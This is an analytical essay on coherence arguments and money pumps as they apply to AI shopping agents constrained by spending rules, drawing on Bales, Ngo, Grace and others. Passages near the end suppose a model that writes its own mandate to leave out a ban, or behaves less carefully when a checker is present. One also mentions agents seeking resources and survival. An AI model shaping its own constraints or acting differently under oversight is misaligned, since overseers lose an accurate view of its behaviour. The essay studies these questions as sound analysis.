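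Perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't have prevented this, since an agent can act coherently on a false story it believes. Bales makes this point about AI in general. People usually take advantage of one another through fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory doesn't protect against any of these. Someone who can't exploit an agent's preference cycle can often cheat the agent another way.

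### Why an outside repair may be enough

This is one of the reasons Bales gives for thinking that complete immunity to money pumps may not be worth achieving. The effort of making preferences consistent could instead go into improving the system's ability to, say, judge investments. Choosing as a perfect expected utility maximizer would also take an impractical amount of computation if the system represented the world in fine detail. Bales therefore expects only a push towards coherence, strongest in situations that the system often encounters and where exploitation is a serious risk.

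A spending rule weakens that push further, because it makes exploitation less likely without lowering the cost of changing the model. Suppose an operator loses $300 a month to the cycle between the three phone plans, a rule that blocks it costs $200 to write, and retraining the model costs $100,000. The rule would pay for itself in about three weeks, while retraining would take almost 28 years to do so.

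Replacing the model can create a cycle of preferences even if each model is consistent. Bales notes that a democracy can behave intransitively because its governments change. One government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and the next prefers Z to X. The same could happen to an operator who changes models every few months. If the first model pays $1 to move from A to B, the second pays $1 to move from B to C, and the third pays $1 to move from C to A, the principal has spent $3 and is back at A. An approver that kept the same valuation across all three models would prevent this.

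### When the developer has a reason to act

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, questions whether coherence arguments predict real behaviour. A traveller pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. The $150 looks wasted if only the traveller's final location matters, but if preferences can apply to whole histories, the traveller may like round trips. On that view, no behaviour is incoherent, as Rohin Shah had argued. If preferences apply only to the state of the world at each moment, they exclude reasonable goals, such as writing a book that somebody will read every year for a thousand years.

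Wei Dai replied to Ngo that an optimizing process tends to detect and fix behaviour that counts as a clear loss by its own criteria. Dai suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no such process in our world is likely to treat them differently. Under this rule, an agent that twitches in a random pattern can't count as pursuing that exact pattern, because nobody selecting or improving agents cares which pattern it is. If an agent pays $3 in total to go from A back to A, a principal who cares only about plans and money counts that as a $3 loss. Ngo replied by endorsing Shah's remark that this kind of argument rests on particular empirical facts about humans, and added that coherence arguments then don't help very much.

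Dai's argument is a good reason to expect somebody to fix the loss, but we can't tell from it whether they will change the agent or its guardrails. An operator who judges the agent by its bank balance may consider the problem solved once a rule blocks the trades. A developer also sees test results and complaints from many customers. If 1,000 operators each spend $200 on the same rule, they spend $200,000 in total, twice the assumed cost of retraining. Changing the model once could save future customers the expense of adding the rule.

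No single operator has a reason to pay for changing the model, and once operators have added rules, the developer may receive few complaints. Changing the model also affects every other use of it. Anthropic suspected that many of the mistakes Claude made while running a shop came from its training to be helpful. A general model that was less eager to please might run a shop better but be less useful as an assistant.

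### Who pays for a wrong purchase

The incentive to repair an agent also depends on who bears the loss. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay merchants but requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, writes that the wallet's terms leave merchants responsible for delivery and returns and preserve existing card protections. But Wagman adds that no rule clearly settles who pays when an agent makes an authorized purchase that is delivered but isn't what the user wanted. The loss could fall on the user, the model provider, the merchant, the shopping platform or the payment company.

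A money pump falls into this gap. The user authorized the agent to spend, the seller supplied every plan, and each payment was within the limit. Unless the user wins a dispute, they lose the $3. The user therefore has the clearest reason at present to want a repair, but can usually change only the rules and instructions.

Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance, perhaps to whoever can prevent them most cheaply. When payment cards moved to chips, the industry made parties that hadn't adopted them bear certain counterfeit losses, which gave those parties a strong incentive to upgrade. In the case of the three plans, this principle would probably put the loss on whoever could most easily keep a record of the trades, and so encourage another rule. If an agent misunderstood its instructions and booked a hotel too far from the beach, the cheapest remedy might be a better model, and the developer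 might have to pay.

Even a developer who had to pay could respond by requiring more approvals. Mastercard also favors controls outside the model. Its technology chief, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that it is important to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and to let a person say no. Wagman expects people to stop approving every purchase because doing so defeats the purpose of an agent. If they stop, developers who are liable for an agent's bad judgment will have more reason to improve the model itself.

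That incentive would be weaker if a developer also earned money from merchants. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet transactions at launch, but a platform that charged a fee on every sale would earn money each time an agent paid to go round the cycle.

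## What the composite's coherence says about the model's goals

Once a rule has stopped the losses, different models can leave the same record of sensible purchases, though the operator may conclude from it that the model has sensible preferences. Three plans are enough to count how many different models would leave that record.

Suppose the model strictly prefers one plan in each pair. Its preferences between A and B, B and C, and A and C can each go either way, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns. Six are rankings and two are cycles. Suppose each of these models is behind the approver that allows a switch only if it adds more value than the fee. The agent starts with A, judges each offer separately, and will pay the $1 fee for any plan it prefers. The seller offers C in place of A, then B in place of A, and then, if the agent holds B, C in place of B.

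| Model's ranking, best first | Executed trades | Refused proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C, B, A | A to B | A to C, B to C |
| B, C, A | A to B | A to C |
| B, A, C | A to B | None |
| None (B over A, C over B, A over C) | A to B | B to C |
| C, A, B | None | A to C |
| None (A over B, B over C, C over A) | None | A to C |
| A, B, C | None | None |
| A, C, B | None | None |

Four of the eight models end with B after making the same purchases, and one of those four has the cycle from the running example. The executed trades show that the model prefers B to A, but they don't show its other two preferences.

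The composite's choices also give no evidence about whether the model is consistent. If all eight patterns are equally likely beforehand, the chance of a cycle is 2 in 8, the same as the 1 in 4 chance among models that buy B. Equal odds are probably too pessimistic for current models, since a single ranking predicted most of the choices in Zhou and Ackerman's tests. But that evidence comes from testing models directly, and seeing the composite buy B adds nothing to it.

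A log of refused proposals is much more useful. Each of the four models that buy B leaves a different log, so an operator can pick out the cyclic one, which proposed C in place of B but had declined C in place of A. The log must also include declined offers, because otherwise a model that declined C would look the same as one that was never offered it. Even this log doesn't distinguish between all the models that keep A, because the seller never gets to offer them C in place of B.

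The operator can learn more by choosing the offers. At a fee of 50 cents, the approver would also allow the switches from A to C and from C to B, since each adds $1 of value. An operator who ran three simulated errands, two starting with A and one with C, could learn all three preferences from what the agent bought and declined. A seller has no reason to arrange offers this way.

The gap grows with the number of plans. Five plans give ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of preference, of which 120 are rankings. A run of approved upgrades that moves one step at a time from the worst plan to the best reveals four of the ten preferences.

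### When the surroundings explain the choice

Social scientists have argued about a similar inference for decades. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn discussed it in a 1994 article on rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by supposing that people choose the best means to their ends. Protevi (2016) summarizes their position in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. Satz and Ferejohn think the theory need not be read as describing what goes on in people's heads, although most philosophers read it that way. They think its best explanations often rest on the situation people are in.

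A competitive firm, for example, acts as if it maximizes profit, whatever its managers want. Political parties are more predictable than individual voters. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk because they might not survive a bad year. In such cases, different individuals would behave in much the same way. Satz and Ferejohn conclude that the theory is most credible where scarcity severely limits choice, and they warn against using those cases to build a general theory of human psychology.

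The composite fits this account in one respect, because it never pays for trades that bring it back to where it started. This would still be true if any of the other seven models replaced the one with the cycle. But the comparison also makes the inference about the model look weaker. In Satz and Ferejohn's cases, the environment favours people whose motives suit it. A firm that ignores profit may go bankrupt, so a firm's survival is some evidence of how it is run. An approver blocks trades without removing the models that propose them, so all eight patterns survive.

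The philosopher Andy Clark reached a similar view from cognitive science. *Economic Reason* (Clark, 1996) describes human reasoning as a series of quick adaptive responses that depend closely on external structures. The longer abstract, *External Structure*, describes these structures, which include social and economic institutions, as filters and constraints on possible responses, and a spending rule is literally a filter of this kind.

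*Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions* (Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca, 2019) discusses Clark's view in detail. Clark thinks that standard economics works where the environment favours actions that fit a particular set of preferences. Those preferences are "imposed by the wider situation and need not be echoed in individual psychology." Gode and Sunder's random traders are an extreme example. Clark expected this to hold more for firms than for consumers, whose choices are less constrained by institutions. A consumer who shops through an agent with a strict mandate is probably constrained somewhat more like a firm.

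One objection to both accounts is that they leave out the cause of the action. Ferejohn (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1*, reports Philip Pettit's argument that a genuine causal explanation of what people do must track how they actually deliberate. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, maintains that preferences are a person's own overall comparisons of the options and can't be defined by choices. Satz and Ferejohn can reply that many different motives produce the same behaviour, so an account of one person's motives can't replace the structural explanation. They also accept that a structural explanation must be compatible with at least one account of the individuals involved.

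How much this objection matters depends on what one wants to know. The approver's list of values won't help an operator understand why the model keeps proposing C, but it is almost all one needs to tell whether the composite will lose money to the seller.

Gallagher and colleagues raise a different problem, which does affect predictions of behaviour. Institutions make new actions possible as well as ruling others out. A firm may change its price to find out how competitors will react, and a shopper may haggle partly to build trust with a seller. Gallagher and colleagues also think consumers depend on market structures as much as firms do. Spending rules also make new actions possible, such as splitting a product to fit under a payment limit, and studying the limit alone would not reveal that anyone would do this.

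Clark's claim that psychology stops mattering is also too strong when applied to the composite. Half of the models in the table never propose the switch to B, so the principal misses a $1 gain.

Protevi also warns about designing institutions so that people will behave like the theory's rational maximizers. An operator may have good reasons to design a spending agent's guardrails this way, but then can't treat the agent's orderly purchases as evidence that the model was already a maximizer.

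### How much an expected utility model predicts

Even when an agent has no rules, the fact that it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility may reveal less about its goals than it seems to. Rohin Shah's argument, as Grace reconstructs it, uses the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far, and 0 to anything else. The creature then maximizes its utility perfectly, and the same construction works for any other behaviour. A system that maximizes expected utility therefore need not pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and goal pursuit is the part of the prediction about advanced AI that worries people.

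Bales applies the point to a money pump. If an agent pays a penny for each swap from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple, one can say it wanted something different at each time, much as Ngo's traveller might like round trips.

Grace accepts that no behaviour is impossible for a coherent agent, but objects that Shah's argument concerns logical possibility, while people need probabilities. Pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour much more likely without ruling anything else out. Suppose a creature treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, and so sometimes trades at a loss. If it becomes coherent, Grace expects it to settle on a value of about twelve. It is much less likely to start preferring one exact sequence of trades, or wanting to ride a dolphin.

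Grace also expects coherent agents to be more effective on average, because they waste less. Two drivers with different destinations who keep swapping seats won't get as far in either direction as one of them would alone. Grace offers these claims only as plausible hypotheses, but a forecast can be useful without being certain, so they still answer Shah's argument as a general objection.

In the running example, Grace's expectation gives a fairly specific forecast. The smallest repair to the model's cycle is to reverse any one of its three preferences.

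| Preference that changes | New ranking, best first | Principal's net value without rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B over A | A, C, B | $50 |
| C over B | B, A, C | $51 |
| A over C | C, B, A | $49 |

In the last column, the agent starts with A and judges the usual $1 offers one at a time. All three repairs end the money pump, but none gives the model the principal's ranking of B, C, A, which would take two changes. Pressure to stop wasting money can therefore leave the model consistently preferring the wrong plan, which here costs the principal $1.

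Bales answers the triviality problem by restricting the utility functions that the system might have. The probabilities need restricting too, since strange beliefs can explain strange behaviour as easily as strange desires can. Some of the restrictions might come from evidence about current training methods, or from general considerations, such as that simple utility functions are easier to compute with. With enough restrictions, it becomes informative to model the system as maximising expected utility. If a system valued every chess game it won, wherever and whenever it played, we might expect it to seek resources and try to survive, because both would help it win more games.

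This answer requires someone to know a good deal about the system's goals before using the theory. The original argument was attractive because it seemed to let people predict a lot from very little. Bales wonders whether such knowledge, once people have it, will be more useful than the formal model, and recommends using several kinds of model together, including game theory and less formal ideas about goals.

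For the composite, the obvious restriction is that only the current plan and the money count. The prediction that the composite won't pay to return to the same plan could then turn out false. But the operator put those values into the approver, so if the prediction comes true, the operator has learned that the approver's code works. The model might still care about an offer's label or its position on the page.

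### Three forecasts that need different evidence

An operator might want to predict what the composite will buy, predict what the model would do without its rules, or find out whether the model has any lasting goals. The purchases are the easiest to predict. In the example, an agent that starts with A will buy either B or nothing, and one fact about the model determines which. If the record contains a purchase that lowers the principal's total, either the approver failed or the trade bypassed it.

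This forecast concerns consistency of choice, whatever process produces it. *The roots of rationality* calls this the economic sense of rationality and distinguishes it from the quality of the reasoning behind a decision. Purchases made under strict rules are poor evidence about reasoning, so the other two forecasts need evidence from the model itself. At least three situations could provide it.

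Some learners adapt when something outside them changes their actions, and others ignore the change. A model that adapts plans with the rules in mind, treating them as part of its environment, so changing a rule can reveal the model's preferences.

Suppose an operator simulates the seller's three offers twice, once with the ban on switching from C to A and once without it. The model knows about all three offers and about the ban. If it has the cycle and reasons backward, it buys B without the ban and refuses B with it. None of the other seven patterns produces this change. A model with a consistent ranking would never plan to spend $3 on getting back to A, so the ban takes away nothing it wanted. A model with the opposite cycle refuses B in both runs.

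The prediction fails if the model buys B under the ban, moves on to C, and then proposes the forbidden switch back to A. In that case, the model would be judging each offer alone. Its choices would also reveal the cycle, because only a model that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would make all three proposals. The test assumes that the model treats simulated offers like real ones and that its answers are stable enough to compare across the two runs.

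If a cyclic model that plans ahead helps write a mandate, it also has a reason to leave out the ban, because without the ban it gets B, which it prefers to A. The consistent models have no such reason. However, a missing ban is only weak evidence of cyclic preferences, since the model may not have thought of including it.

If someone uses the model without the rules, we would expect it to complete the trades it used to propose. If the log contains the cyclic pattern from the table and the model still judges each offer alone, it should pay $3 per cycle to any seller who offers the three switches in order. The prediction fails if the model now declines switches that it regularly proposed when the rules were in place.

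A model that has learned that a checker will catch its mistakes might propose trades carelessly, and take more care when its own decision is final. An operator who judged the model by those proposals would underestimate how careful it is without the checker. An operator could also make the opposite error. The cyclic model that looks ahead has an empty log, so an operator who relied on the log would expect it to buy nothing, but without the ban it buys B.

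Bales argues that developers apply most of their effort in a training environment, so a system may approximate an expected utility maximizer more closely in situations that resemble its training than in others. If rules blocked the model's bad trades during training, its consistency is especially uncertain in a market without those rules. Testing the model in such a market with simulated money would be more reliable than extrapolating from purchases it made under the rules.

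**Other training has made the model consistent anyway.** A model might learn consistent habits from work that has nothing to do with phone plans. In that case, its choices among the three plans should fit one of the six rankings, whether the rules are on or off, and should stay the same when somebody rewords or reorders the offers. Without rules, it could cost the principal at most $1 in the example, because it would never complete a money-losing cycle. A cycle that came back every time the operator repeated the offers would count against the prediction, but one odd answer wouldn't, since a consistent model can make a random mistake.

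Bales doubts that more intelligence automatically brings more consistency. Humans violate the axioms of expected utility theory, while many other animals at least roughly satisfy them. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and has more detailed preferences about them, so its preferences have more ways to conflict. Bales doesn't consider this decisive, and measurements of current models' consistency are mixed and could support either side.

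A further complication arises if one AI system trains the next. Suppose a model with the cyclic preferences from the running example has to design a consistent successor. It must leave one of its own preferences out of the successor, for example by making the successor prefer C to A. The successor would then pay $1 to move from A to C, although its designer would pay $1 to move from C to A. The designer would see this as paying to make things worse. Bales points out that such a designer might not want to remove the inconsistency, at least if it cares about the results regardless of which system produces them.

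### Whether the model has lasting goals

Finding a ranking in a model's proposals doesn't settle whether the model has goals that persist across tasks. A model can choose consistently among phone plans with no goal beyond the next choice, or pursue a lasting goal, such as saving money, inconsistently.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, argues that advanced systems probably won't have permanent final goals. "Strong coherence" means that a system's decisions are well described as maximizing one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod instead favours shard theory, in which values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts and are strengthened or weakened by reinforcement. The main evidence is that people and other mammals value play and friendship for their own sake, even though evolution selected for reproductive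 success, and that no single fixed goal predicts their behaviour well. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent as training continues.

If the model in the example had a lasting preference for plan C, the preference would probably also appear outside the checkout. The model might recommend C in a written comparison, leave room for C when drafting a mandate, or look for another seller after the approver refused the switch. If the preference disappeared whenever the task or the label changed, that would suggest a contextual habit rather than a lasting goal. The utility–behaviour gap that Zhou and Ackerman found is some evidence of this kind, though it covers particular tasks and models and doesn't rule out other kinds of lasting goals.

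Commenters on the essay disagreed. One thought that contextual values are compatible with goal-directed behaviour. In this commenter's view, the influences inside an agent would gradually stop working against one another in the matters the agent cares about most, but the agent would have no reason to turn itself into a maximizer of a single function. Another expected somebody to build a strongly coherent agent eventually, even if most AI systems never became one, and thought that a single such agent would be dangerous.

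A third commenter argued that a fixed-goal optimizer must be possible in principle, because one can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates its plans. The result may be inefficient, but it pursues a fixed goal. An operator whose code uses a stored list of values to pick the best offer does this on a small scale. The composite then pursues the goal in the list as long as the list stays the same, even if the model has no lasting goals.
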